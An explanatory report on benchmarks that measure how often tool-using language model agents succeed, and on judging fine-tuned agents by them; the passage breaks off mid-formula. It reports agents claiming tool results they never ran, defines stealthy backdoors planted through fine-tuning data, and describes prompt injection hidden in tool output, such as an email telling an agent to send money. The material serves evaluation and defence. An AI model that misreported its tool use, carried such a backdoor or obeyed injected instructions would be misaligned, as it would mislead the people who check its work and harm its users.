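# Task-success benchmarks for tool-using language model agents and their use in judging fine-tuned agents

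## What a task-success benchmark measures, and why fine-tuned agents are judged by one

A task-success benchmark tests how well a language model completes tasks using tools. Each task has a goal, some tools for reaching it (such as a browser, a command line or a database interface) and a check for success. The model works on the task until it stops or runs out of turns, and then the check records a pass or a fail. The share of passes is the task success rate, or TSR. Researchers and companies use this rate to compare models and to see whether fine-tuning has made a model better or worse.

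In this literature, an *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads some text, acts through a tool, reads the result, and continues until it stops.

### One task, from request to verdict

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025) built *τ-bench*, a set of customer-service tasks for an invented online shop and an invented airline. In one shop task, a customer called Mei Davis has received a water bottle, a pet bed and an office chair. She wants to return the bottle and exchange the other two items for the cheapest versions. If the shop will allow only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both amounts.

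A second language model plays Mei Davis from a short written instruction that the agent never sees. The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on, which here is the simulated customer and the shop's database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. It starts each task in the same state. The agent can reach the database only through fifteen tools, seven of which change records. A *tool call* is structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. To return goods, the agent must supply an order number, a list of items and a payment method.

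The model only writes that text. The *scaffold*, the code and prompts around the model, gives it the shop's policy and the list of tools, picks tool calls out of its output, runs them, and adds the results to the history that the model reads next. Small choices in this code can matter a lot. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) describes a scaffold that looked first for a final answer, so when a model wrote a tool call and a final answer together, the episode ended and the call never ran. Largely for this reason, some agents reported tool results without having run any tool, one of them in 42.5% of its recorded runs.

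An *episode* is one attempt by an agent at one task. In a good episode, a customer named Mei Davis might ask to return a bottle and exchange a bed and a chair for cheaper ones. The agent asks for her name and postcode, then looks up her account and order. The shop's policy allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, so she must choose. The agent looks up the cheaper bed and chair, works out the savings, and tells her that the return would save her 54.04 dollars and the exchange 41.64. She picks the return. The agent asks her to confirm, and when she does, it makes the only call in the conversation that changes a record. She has no further requests, so the episode ends. The *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of observations and actions in the episode.

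The *grader* then scores the episode. In τ-bench, it is a program that runs two tests. It compares the final database with the one the correct return would have produced, and it searches the agent's messages for the strings "54.04" and "41.64". The episode scores 1 if both tests pass and 0 otherwise. The agent's tone and the order in which it looked things up don't affect the score. The tests also leave out some things that should count. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent that issued the return without asking for confirmation would break the shop's policy but could still score 1.

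Many episodes end before the agent completes a return. τ-bench cuts an agent off after 30 actions. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which covers eight environments, sorts episode endings into five types: the agent finishes normally, its history exceeds the amount of text the model can read, it ignores the required output format, it chooses an action the environment does not offer, or it reaches the turn limit or keeps repeating itself. A formatting mistake and a bad decision about a refund both score 0.

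### The loop in symbols

Let $x$ be the text that the agent starts from: in the example, the shop's policy, the tool descriptions and the customer's first message. At step $t$ the agent chooses an action

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x, h_t), \qquad h_t = (a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}).$$

Here $h_t$ is the history so far, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and the *policy* $\pi_\theta$ is a probability distribution over possible next actions. (This is a different thing from the shop's policy, which is a document.) The environment has a state $s_t$, most of which the agent cannot see. It responds to the action by moving to a new state and returning an observation:

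$$(s_{t+1}, o_t) \sim E(s_t, a_t).$$

Call the finished episode $e$: the trajectory together with the states the environment went through. The grader is a function $g(e) \in \{0, 1\}$, and over $N$ episodes

$$\text{TSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(e_i).$$

Liu et al. and Yao et al. describe this set-up as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (Yang, Bi et al., 2024) describes nearly the same loop, with the model's written reasoning included in each action.

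The "$\sim$" signs indicate random sampling. τ-bench's database always responds to the same call in the same way, but its simulated customer may phrase the same request differently each time, and the agent's output can also vary. An agent therefore has a probability of passing a given task. In 2024, the model GPT-4o passed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of passing the same task eight times in a row was below 25%.

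The weights $\theta$ enter these formulas only through $\pi_\theta$, which also depends on the scaffold. The success rate depends on $E$ and $g$ too, so measuring the effect of a change in the weights requires keeping everything else fixed.

### Why this is unlike an exam

Many tests of language models consist of fixed questions, and a program compares the model's answers with an answer key. This format doesn't suit agent tasks well.

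An agent can usually complete a task correctly in more than one way. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that must find Pittsburgh's art museums in an encyclopedia, locate them on a map, plan an efficient route and write the route into a file in a code repository. The agent could visit those pages in many orders. Some earlier benchmarks compared the agent's actions with a reference list, which would fail a correct solution that used different actions. WebArena's grader checks the file's final contents instead. *WebAgent-R1* (2025), a study on training web agents, gives the same reason for grading only the final goal.

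Actions also change the environment, sometimes permanently, so an early mistake can rule out later steps in a way that a wrong answer on an exam does not. In one failed τ-bench episode, a customer wanted to exchange a couple of items. The shop's policy permits only one exchange call per order, so the agent should have listed every item before making the call. Instead, it exchanged one item immediately, which made the second exchange impossible, and nothing it did later could have made the episode a success.

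Errors also accumulate over the course of a task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, and can never recover from a mistake will pass 95% of five-step tasks but only 70% of 35-step tasks. AgentBench's database tasks take about five turns and its household tasks about 35. Real agents do sometimes recover, so these pass rates are too low, and Gurram's experiment gives some idea of how often they fail to recover. Gurram ran seven models on simulated calendar, weather and medical tools, and ran each task twice. In one run, the test code intercepted the agent's first tool call and replaced one argument with a wrong but valid value, such as another city. The agent then saw the result of the altered call and carried on.

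The error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5% over 1,085 pairs of runs, so one bad argument cut the share of correct runs by nearly half, from 47.6% to 25.5%. Gurram's checker inspects the arguments that actually ran, so an agent could pass only by noticing the odd result and making the call again. Two of the seven models showed no effect, because one rarely ran its tools and the other mostly wrote calls that the tools rejected. Where the altered call ran without errors, the error rate rose by 44.7 points. Gurram limits these numbers to one scaffold and one set of toy tools, and they shouldn't be applied to a current frontier model. Still, the direction is as expected, since a slight loss of skill at single steps can become a large loss in completed tasks.

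### From 2023 to late 2026

WebArena appeared in July 2023 with 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. Its best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of them, while people completed 78.24%. AgentBench followed a month later and tested 27 models. τ-bench added the simulated customer and the rulebook in June 2024. A year later, *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) gave the customer tools as well, so the agent had to guide the customer through part of the work, as in technical support. Sierra, the company behind the series, released *𝜏³-Bench* in March 2026, adding live voice calls and a bank with 698 internal documents. By September, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had replaced the banking tasks in its index with AutomationBench, a set of office workflows across simulated business applications, and had moved to a harder version of Terminal-Bench,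 whose tasks run on a command line. Laboratories now report such scores when they announce models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, for example, lists 51.4% on AutomationBench and 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use. Research on fine-tuned agents moves more slowly, and much of it has used τ-bench and WebArena.

### Fine-tuning on trajectories

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on data from the job it is meant to do. For an agent, the data are trajectories. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process, in which a developer takes a base model, often from a public repository, buys or collects trajectories, and trains the model on them. Largely because human demonstrations are expensive, developers increasingly have a powerful "teacher" model do the tasks, record what it does, and train a cheaper "student" model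 on the recordings. The student models in the paper's experiments were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and learned from about 4,000 samples for the τ-bench shop and about 45,000 for WebArena. Large laboratories also train models for particular kinds of work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement of September 2026 mentions "targeted training for professional environments".

In supervised fine-tuning, the student learns to imitate. Given a collection $D$ of recorded trajectories, training looks for weights that make the recorded actions likely:

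$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,h)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x, h_t)\right].$$

At each step, training raises the probability that the student takes the teacher's action, given what the teacher had seen by then. The observations serve only as context. The training objective does not include the grader, although a developer may well use one beforehand to discard failed attempts.

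Reinforcement learning puts the grader at the centre. The model makes its own attempts, the grader scores them, and training makes the successful kinds of behaviour more likely:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{e \sim (\pi_\theta, E)}\left[g(e)\right].$$

This quantity is the expected success rate on the training tasks. The method suits jobs where many trajectories are acceptable and nobody wants to specify the best one. It also rewards anything the grader wrongly passes. *WebAgent-R1* applies reinforcement learning to web agents, and *MUA-RL* (2025) applies it to agents that talk with users and tests them on τ-bench and τ²-bench.

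Either way, the developer needs test tasks that the model did not train on. WebArena-Lite, a version of WebArena, reserves 165 human-checked tasks for testing and leaves the other 647 for training. The two sets may still be similar, because WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, with about three versions of each. A training task and a test task can differ in little more than the name of a website or product.

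Fine-tuning can also raise an agent's score without improving its understanding of the tasks. For example, an agent that used to fail because it wrote its actions in the wrong format will succeed more often once it learns the format. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) uses tasks from AgentBench and elsewhere to examine whether imitation teaches the meaning of the tools or just the interface.

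### Backdoors and clean performance

Fine-tuning can also add behaviour that the developer never wanted. A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that stays dormant until a particular *trigger* appears in the model's input. Writing $z$ for the trigger, and adapting Boisvert and colleagues' definition to the notation above, a backdoored agent follows

$$\pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x, h_t) = \begin{cases} \pi^{\text{planted}}(\,\cdot \mid x, h_t) & \text{if } z \text{ appears in } x \text{ or } h_t,\\ \pi^{\text{normal}}(\,\cdot \mid x, h_t) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

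This is the attacker's ideal, which a real model will only approximate. The backdoor may come from tampered trajectories, from a base model that already contained it, or from a website or tool that misled the teacher during data collection. The condition includes the history $h_t$ because the trigger can appear in something the environment returns as well as in the user's request, a point Yang and colleagues stress. They also describe backdoors that alter only the intermediate steps and leave the final answer correct.

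*Clean performance* is the agent's task success rate when no trigger is present. An attacker wants to keep it high, because a developer who sees an agent fail at ordinary work will probably not deploy it. Boisvert and colleagues therefore call an attack stealthy when the agent reliably shows the planted behaviour on the trigger and its task success rate stays high.

### What people ask of the number

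People put two questions to a success rate after fine-tuning. Did the training help? And did it damage the agent's ordinary work?

Showing that targeted training improved an agent requires both a higher score and a reason to credit the training for it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, compared with 18.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also credits the new model to advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the targeted training contributed.

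The second question arises whenever a developer specialises a model, for instance when an agent trained on shop tasks must still handle airline bookings. It is more pressing when the training data might be tainted. The developer hopes to find no difference, which is harder to establish because a small or noisy test will often show none, whatever the training did. A clear fall in clean performance is a good reason to investigate. A steady success rate is weaker evidence about backdoors, since harmless fine-tuning and a well-made attack would both produce it.

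## Choosing a benchmark for web, shell or database work

A benchmark can reveal damage from fine-tuning only in the skills its tasks require, and only in an agent that passes some of those tasks and fails others. The common benchmarks differ in what they simulate, what actions the agent can take and whether they include training tasks, so the same score means something different on each.

### Web work: WebArena and its offshoots

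Zhou and colleagues chose the sites for WebArena by going through about 200 examples from their own browser histories. Four kinds of site stood out, so they built a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site (a copy of GitLab) and a content management system for running a shop. The agent also gets a map, a calculator, a scratchpad, an English Wikipedia and some user manuals. Everything runs on the tester's own machines with content copied from real sites, so the pages don't change over time and no site can block the agent as a bot.

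The agent can click, hover, type, press keys, scroll, switch tabs and open a web address. It reads each page as a screenshot, as raw HTML or as an *accessibility tree*, an outline of the page's links, buttons and text that leaves out most of the layout code.

The task writers had instructions to avoid requests that an agent could complete in one or two actions, and to add constraints that made a request unusual. They also had to phrase each request as a template. For example, the template for "Create a Reddit account identical to my GitLab one" has blanks in place of the two site names. The writers filled the blanks in different ways to get several tasks from each template. Depending on the task, the agent has to find a page, change something on the site, or answer a factual question, such as when the user last bought shampoo.

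WebArena has no training set, so people who fine-tune web agents tend to use the split in WebArena-Lite. *WebATLAS* (2025) names WebRL and Plan-and-Act as earlier projects that used this subset.

In *WebArena-Verified*, ServiceNow kept the original sites and repaired the tasks, reviewing every task, reference answer and grader by hand. The agent must now end with a structured answer that states what kind of work it did (retrieving, changing or navigating) and whether it succeeded. ServiceNow's documentation lists 258 tasks in the smaller Hard subset, but the abstract of the paper, *WebArena Verified*, gives 137, so a score on this subset needs to be reported with the number of tasks.

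The best scores on WebArena Verified in late 2026 are close together. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), from a Shanghai company that trains computer-use agents, lists the company's own 397-billion-parameter model at 73.9%, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 at 71.6%, and Claude Fable 5 at 71.3%. The company's smallest model, with 9 billion parameters, reaches 67.2% after heavy training on desktop and web trajectories, though a count elsewhere in the report, 521 of 812 tasks, would make that 64.2%. On the original WebArena of Zhou and colleagues, an agent called OpAgent ranks first on a leaderboard kept by the company Steel, with 71.6%, about five times the best score of 2023.

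Scores on these benchmarks measure a model and its scaffold together. In *Web$hell*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna on WebArena Verified with four different web interfaces. The model passed 26.4% of tasks with an interface that mostly supplied cleaned-up page text, and 57.5% and 57.8% with two that kept the pages' buttons and forms visible. It passed 67.9% with the researchers' own interface, which labels every control and shows the agent what changed after each action.

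In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on all 165 tasks and got 30.9% at best, or 38.2% after people had corrected the grader's mistakes. The models at the top of the WebArena Verified list score some 40 points higher on overlapping tasks. They are newer than GPT-5.5, but age seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. The study's scaffold, which limited the agent to 25 actions, probably accounts for much of it. The 30.9% is a useful baseline for that scaffold but shouldn't be taken as a measure of what frontier models can do.

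In *WebArena-Pro*, a newer successor to WebArena, Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) try to fix the original's design as well as its errors. They object that WebArena covers few applications, reuses a small set of templates across many tasks, and lets changes from one task carry over into the next. Their benchmark has 300 individually written tasks on 20 applications, ranging from email and team chat to accounting and photo libraries. Some tasks require the agent to listen to audio or watch video. OpenAI's Codex scaffold with GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 tie for the top score at 62.3%. The best models scored 30.3% in a plainer research scaffold.

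### Shell work: from one command to a whole job

NL2SH-ALFA (2025) gives the model an instruction in English and asks for one line of Bash, the usual command language of Linux. It has 600 hand-checked test pairs and a separate training set of 40,939 pairs, by far the cleanest division between training and testing among the benchmarks discussed here. The model isn't shown the result of its command and gets only one try, so this isn't an agent test by this report's definition. It can show that fine-tuning has damaged a model's grasp of Bash syntax, but not whether the model still notices an error message and recovers.

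The operating-system tasks in AgentBench require the agent to work over several turns, sending commands to a real Linux system inside a container (an isolated, disposable copy of a machine). Some tasks are questions with a definite answer, such as how many files in a folder meet some condition. Others require a change to the machine, which a script then checks. There are 144 test tasks and 26 development tasks, but no training set. GPT-4 passed 42.4% of the test tasks in 2023, though that score is now only of historical interest.

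Terminal-Bench is closer to an engineer's daily work. Each task has its own container, a written goal and a set of tests, and may involve compiling old software, configuring a server or training a small model. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, all for testing. The *GPT-5.5* page in the gentic.news model directory lists that model first on version 2.1, with 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. The page is undated, and the record is probably higher now, because OpenAI has since released stronger models and Artificial Analysis has moved to a harder edition, as mentioned above.

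Of these, only Terminal-Bench seriously tests a frontier model's planning. The AgentBench tasks are a closer match for a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to handle routine file operations, and NL2SH-ALFA is a sensible addition that takes little compute to run.

### Databases and customer service

In AgentBench's database tasks, the agent writes and runs SQL queries on a live database to answer questions from the tables or to insert, update or delete rows. The set has 300 test tasks and 60 development tasks. GPT-4 passed 32.0% in 2023. The tasks suit an agent that analysts will use to query data, since the model works directly with the database.

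τ-bench, by contrast, puts its fixed tools and its rulebook in between. The shop has 115 test tasks and 500 separate training tasks. That training set is one reason the shop appears so often in research on fine-tuning. The airline has 50 test tasks and no training set, which makes it a natural check on whether an agent tuned for the shop has lost anything elsewhere. With 50 tasks, though, a single changed result moves the success rate by two percentage points.

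τ²-bench keeps the airline's 50 tasks, has 114 for the shop, and adds 114 in telecom support. A program produced the telecom tasks by combining small faults, such as a phone left in flight mode, into larger problems. It generated 2,285 of them, from which Barres and Dong kept 114. Later releases of the code divide the tasks of all three domains into a training part and a test part. That helps anyone who wants to train on telecom, but the held-out part is then smaller than the benchmark people usually quote.

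The three domains of τ²-bench differ in difficulty. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that τ²-bench runs averaged 24.9 steps in airline, 26.6 in retail and 59.6 in telecom. The three models whose results it compares, all from around 2025, scored roughly 74 to 79% in retail but only 34 to 49% in telecom, so a plain average across domains would hide this gap.

Newer models have reversed that order. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on a corrected version of τ²-bench. With GPT-5.2 playing the customer, it scored 82% on airline tasks, 87% on retail and 94% on telecom. When Gemini 3 Flash also played the customer, the airline score dropped to 72%. These scores date from the first half of 2026, and Gemini 3 Flash was already a small, fast model at the time.

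### Ordinary tasks paired with attacks

AgentDojo (2024) was built for security research. Its 97 ordinary tasks take place in a simulated workspace, a Slack-like chat, a travel agency and a bank, where the agent uses tools to read email, book hotels or pay bills. It also has 629 security cases that combine an ordinary task with a *prompt injection* attack, in which someone hides an instruction in the data that a tool returns, such as a line in an email telling the agent to send money. Separate checks test whether the agent completed the ordinary task and whether it obeyed the attacker.

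AgentDyn is a fork (a separately developed version) of AgentDojo. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B and tested it on three of AgentDyn's task groups: daily life, banking and workspace. Before fine-tuning, the model completed between 50% and 69% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the group.

AgentDojo's pairing of ordinary tasks with injection checks saves researchers work when they study backdoors. The ordinary tasks measure clean performance, and the checks that detect a successful injection also detect the same harmful action when a planted trigger causes it. With WebArena or τ-bench, researchers have to build that second check themselves. However, AgentDojo's ordinary tasks are fairly short, so an agent that has become worse at long tasks could still do well.

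### Closeness to the job, and coverage of tools

The first criterion is how closely the benchmark resembles the work that the agent will do. WebArena is a close match for a web agent that works in a shop's back office, but WebArena-Pro is a better choice for one that sorts email or edits designs. A benchmark that includes the right type of application can still be a poor match. For example, WebArena-Pro contains two file-storage applications, NextCloud and MyDrive, that organise folders and permissions differently, and Kerboua and colleagues point out that skill with one may not carry over to the other.

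The form of interaction matters as much as the subject. WebArena has no customer to talk to, so if an agent stopped asking before it changed an order, its score might stay the same. A developer who wants to detect damage from fine-tuning also needs some tasks unlike the training data, because fine-tuning exercises the skills it targets and may neglect the rest.

Even within one domain, a benchmark with many tasks can test only a few skills. Keren and colleagues measure this using each task's tool sequence, which is the ordered list of tool names in its reference solution, without the arguments. For example, two tasks that differ only in which customer's order is cancelled have the same tool sequence.

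The first measure is an edit distance, the smallest total weight of the edits needed to turn one sequence of tools into another. Adding or removing a tool has a weight of 1. Replacing a tool with one that does nearly the same job, such as a search for direct flights with a search for one-stop flights, has a weight of 0.33. The weight is 0.66 for replacing one tool that only reads records with another, or one tool that changes records with another. A high average distance between tasks means that they require different procedures.

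The second measure is the type-token ratio, which in linguistics is the share of distinct words in a text. The study applies it to short runs of consecutive tools instead of words. Suppose one task requires *find order, check status, cancel* and another requires *find order, check status, refund*. Together they contain four pairs of neighbouring tools, of which three are distinct, so the ratio for pairs is 0.75. The study averages this ratio over run lengths of two to six tools.

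TASTE creates benchmark tasks by choosing a tool sequence first and then writing a story to fit it, whereas task writers usually start with the story. A simple statistical model generates thousands of plausible tool sequences, a clustering step selects a varied set, and language models write a customer, a request and database records for each one. The resulting benchmark has as many tasks per domain as τ²-bench, but its average edit distance is up to 124% higher and its type-token ratio up to 111% higher, depending on the domain.

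Scores on the new tasks were mostly much lower. With GPT-5.2 as the customer, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 82% to 56% on airline tasks, from 87% to 55% on shop tasks and from 94% to 61% on telecom tasks. Qwen-32B, however, rose from 28% to 31% on telecom tasks. We can't tell from this experiment how much of the fall comes from the new tool sequences, and so from narrow coverage in the old tasks, because the last step in TASTE deliberately makes tasks harder. It adds vaguer and less cooperative customers, and decoy records such as a fully booked flight on the right route. In tests with two agents, this step alone reduced success rates by 36 to 55% relative to the same tasks before hardening.

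If no task in a benchmark requires a particular tool, that tool can break without affecting the success rate. Even if one task in a hundred requires it, a complete failure of the tool lowers the rate by at most one percentage point, which most readers would put down to noise. Before running a benchmark on a fine-tuned agent, it is worth counting how many tasks require each tool the agent will use in practice.

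### What an episode costs

Comparing a fine-tuned agent with another agent takes at least two full runs, and usually several more. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, a web-navigation task cost between 2.2 and 4.4 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna, averaged over WebArena Verified and one other benchmark. At that rate, running all 812 WebArena Verified tasks would cost roughly $18 to $36. Keren and colleagues spent $520 evaluating 11 pairings of an agent with a simulated customer. Each pairing covered at least 278 tasks, so an episode cost at most about 17 cents, including the simulated customer's side.

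Those are small sums, and for many teams time and setup matter more. The environment is slow. Yang and colleagues estimate from published logs that web pages take up about 34% of the running time on WebArena, and the simulated customer and tools about 41% on τ²-bench. WebArena also needs a lot of disk space, with more than 100 gigabytes for the original GitLab site alone. WebArena-Lite cuts the number of episodes by four fifths but gives a noisier estimate.

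A weak agent tends to keep taking unproductive steps until something stops it, so a small model can take longer to test than a larger one. On AgentCE-Bench, a set of planning puzzles that Yang and colleagues designed to avoid slow environments, the smallest model they tried, with 0.8 billion parameters, took an average of 283.5 steps per task and solved almost nothing. A model from the same family with 9 billion parameters averaged 134.1 steps and finished the whole test in about half the time.

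### Exposure of the tasks

All of these benchmarks are public, and most publish their reference answers along with the tasks, so a model's training data may include them if it contains recent text from the internet. Agents may also be able to access the answers during a test, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report of WebArena in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*. They also repaired this fault.

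Memorisation matters less when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning than it does for a leaderboard, since both versions share the same pre-training and had the same chance to memorise tasks. Public tasks may still understate the damage from fine-tuning, because recalling an answer takes less skill than working it out. A damaged model could keep passing the tasks it remembers while failing new ones of the same difficulty.

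Exposure during fine-tuning is more serious, because only the fine-tuned version benefits. It can also be unintentional. AgentInstruct, a popular public collection of trajectories for fine-tuning, includes episodes on AgentBench's operating-system and database tasks, so a model tuned on it has trained on the format and probably on some tasks very similar to those in the test. WebArena's shared templates create a similar problem, so a developer who makes a new train-test split should keep all the tasks from one template on the same side.

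The surest protection against testing a model on tasks it saw in training is to use tasks that didn't exist when it was trained. Generating 278 such tasks with TASTE cost 725 dollars, or about 2.60 dollars each. A few dozen private tasks modelled on the agent's real work would usefully supplement a public benchmark, even if they were too few to measure the success rate precisely.

### Room for the score to move

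If an agent already fails nearly every task, its score can barely fall when fine-tuning makes it worse. This is a *floor effect*. On AgentCE-Bench, which has 324 tasks, the 0.8-billion-parameter model scored 0.6%, or two passes. If fine-tuning destroyed half of its ability, we would expect it to pass one task. A *ceiling effect* occurs when the tasks are so easy for a strong agent that it can become noticeably worse and still pass nearly all of them.

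A simple model from educational testing, the Rasch model, shows how strong these effects are. Let $a$ be the agent's ability and $b$ the difficulty of the tasks, which for simplicity are all equally hard. The chance of passing a task is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-b)}}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \frac{dp}{da} = p(1-p).$$

The slope $p(1-p)$ measures how much the success rate changes when ability $a$ changes slightly. It peaks at $p = 0.5$ and shrinks towards zero at both ends. If fine-tuning lowers $a$ by 0.5, an agent that passed 50% of tasks will pass about 38%, which is easy to notice. An agent at 95% drops to 92%, and one at 0.6% drops to 0.4%.

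Random noise also shrinks as the success rate nears 0% or 100%, but not enough to make up for the smaller expected fall. Over $N$ tasks, the noise in the measured rate is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. The expected fall divided by this noise is proportional to $\sqrt{N\,p(1-p)}$. To see the same loss of ability equally clearly, a tester would need about 5 times as many tasks for the agent at 95% as for the one at 50%, and about 42 times as many for the agent at 0.6%.

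An average score can hide how much tasks vary in difficulty. An agent that scores 50% on a benchmark might pass each task half the time, or the benchmark might be half trivial tasks and half impossible ones. In the second case, a modest loss of ability would not change the score. Running the unmodified agent a few times on each task will show which case applies.

The highest achievable score may also be below 100%. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reviewed the original WebArena and found enough wrong reference answers, ambiguous tasks and faulty checks to limit scores to around 80%. OpAgent's 71.6% is therefore only roughly 8 points below the limit.

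Late-2026 frontier models are at or near the ceiling on several older tests. Gemini 3 Flash scored 94% in telecom in the spring, so today's larger models can't have much room left there. WebArena-Pro, where the top score is 62.3%, suits them better, as do the newer tests that laboratories quote in their announcements. WebArena-Pro would be a poor choice for small open models, since two Qwen models scored only 5.0% and 15.7% on it in the generic scaffold. Small models also score low on WebArena-Lite, where Qwen3.5 9B passed 13.9% of tasks without fine-tuning, and the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models that *WebAgent-R1* started from passed 6.1% and 8.5%. Qwen3-8B scored 50 to 69% on AgentDyn, which is an almost ideal range by comparison.

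A low score doesn't always rule a benchmark out, because changing the scaffold can sometimes raise it. When Gan and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 9B a running summary of what it had done and learned, its score on WebArena-Lite rose from 13.9% to 18.8% with no change to its weights. If the comparison is between two fine-tuned models, only their scores after training need room to rise or fall. NorthCUA's 9-billion-parameter model scores well above the floor on WebArena Verified, so further training that harmed it would probably lower its score noticeably.

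The table gives each benchmark's size and a representative score. Scores from different rows aren't comparable because the tasks and scaffolds differ.

| Benchmark | Agent works on | Test tasks | Training tasks | Representative scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Four websites, with a map and reference works | 812 | None | OpAgent 71.6% |
| WebArena-Lite | The same sites | 165 | The other 647 from WebArena | GPT-5.5 30.9%, Qwen3.5 9B 13.9% (one research scaffold) |
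| WebArena Verified | The same sites, corrected tasks | 812 (Hard subset: 137 or 258) | None | NorthCUA-Pro 73.9%, GPT-6 Astra 71.6% |
| WebArena-Pro | 20 web applications | 300 | None | GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, 62.3% each |
| NL2SH-ALFA | Single Bash commands | 600 | 40,939 | – |
| AgentBench, operating system | Linux container | 144 | None | GPT-4 42.4% (2023) |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Linux containers | 89 | None | GPT-5.5 83.4% (version 2.1) |
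| AgentBench, database | SQL database | 300 | None | GPT-4 32.0% (2023) |
| τ-bench | Shop and airline tools, simulated customer | 115 shop, 50 airline | 500 shop | GPT-4o about 61% in the shop (2024) |
| τ²-bench | The same, plus telecom support | 114 shop, 50 airline, 114 telecom | Optional division of the same tasks | Gemini 3 Flash 87%, 82% and 94% |
| AgentDojo | Office, chat, travel and bank tools | 97 ordinary, 629 with attacks | None | – |
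| AgentDyn | Similar tools, including daily life | Ordinary and attack tasks | None | Qwen3-8B 50–69% on ordinary tasks |

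## Deciding whether one attempt succeeded

Every score in the table above is the share of episodes that a grader passed, and a grader can be wrong in two ways. A *false positive* is a pass when the agent didn't do the task, and a *false negative* is a fail when it did. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) use *outcome validity* to mean that the grader passes an episode exactly when the agent did the task. No common kind of grader quite achieves this, and their typical mistakes differ because they check different parts of the episode.

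### Matching the answer

The simplest grader compares the agent's final answer with a stored one. Exact matching requires the two strings to be identical, so most of its errors are false negatives. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a WebArena task to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The stored answer is "Acadia National Park", and an agent that puts this name in a full sentence fails.

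Substring matching passes any answer that contains the stored one. WebArena uses it in 176 tasks and exact matching in 45, according to *Surfer 2* (2025). Substring matching would pass the sentence about Acadia, but it also passes some wrong answers. Suppose a customer asks whether a blender's warranty covers the motor, and the correct, stored answer is "covered". An agent that replies "The motor is not covered" passes because its reply contains that word. Similarly, "100" passes when the stored answer is "10", and an agent that lists every possible answer passes because its list includes the correct one.

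Some of these problems are easy to fix. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark of web tasks, matches only whole words and numbers, treats "thirteen" and "13" as equal, and can require that a phrase be absent. *Surfer 2* instead replaced WebArena's string checks with a majority vote of five language-model judges.

No repair helps if the stored text isn't an answer. In the benchmark that Gurram studied, the stored texts were task descriptions, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and the substring check could pass a reply for containing a single word of the description. Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4% on 306 episodes under this check, but 5.6% on the same episodes when a program compared its tool calls and reported values with the correct ones.

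### Comparing the final state

A state grader compares the final state of the agent's environment with a reference and does not check the steps the agent took. *WorkBench* (2024), a set of office tasks, compares the contents of five databases in this way, so an agent can make a mistake, correct it and still pass.

False negatives typically occur when a task has more than one good outcome. Suppose a user asks for a half-hour meeting with Priya on Tuesday afternoon, and Priya is free at two and at three. The reference calendar has the meeting at two. An agent that books three o'clock has done what the user asked, but the grader marks it as a failure. A similar problem arises with compressed archives, which usually record when their files last changed, so two archives with the same contents can differ byte for byte. A better grader would unpack the archive and compare the contents.

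A benchmark designer can either list every acceptable final state or write the task so that only one exists. Yao and colleagues did the second for τ-bench. They ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo, looked at the tasks it rarely or never passed, and rewrote ambiguous instructions. This is why Mei Davis's instruction, described earlier, covers what she wants if the shop allows only one of her two requests.

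False positives occur when the grader compares too few records. If it checks only that Priya's meeting exists, an agent that deleted her other appointments will pass. Zhu and colleagues recommend also comparing records that the task shouldn't change.

The τ-bench grader described earlier combines a state check with substring matching. Let $D$ be the final database, $D^*$ the reference database and $O$ the set of strings that the agent must tell the customer. The reward for an episode is

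$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}, \qquad r_{\text{action}} = \mathbf{1}[D = D^*], \qquad r_{\text{output}} = \prod_{o \in O} \mathbf{1}[o \text{ appears in the agent's messages}],$$

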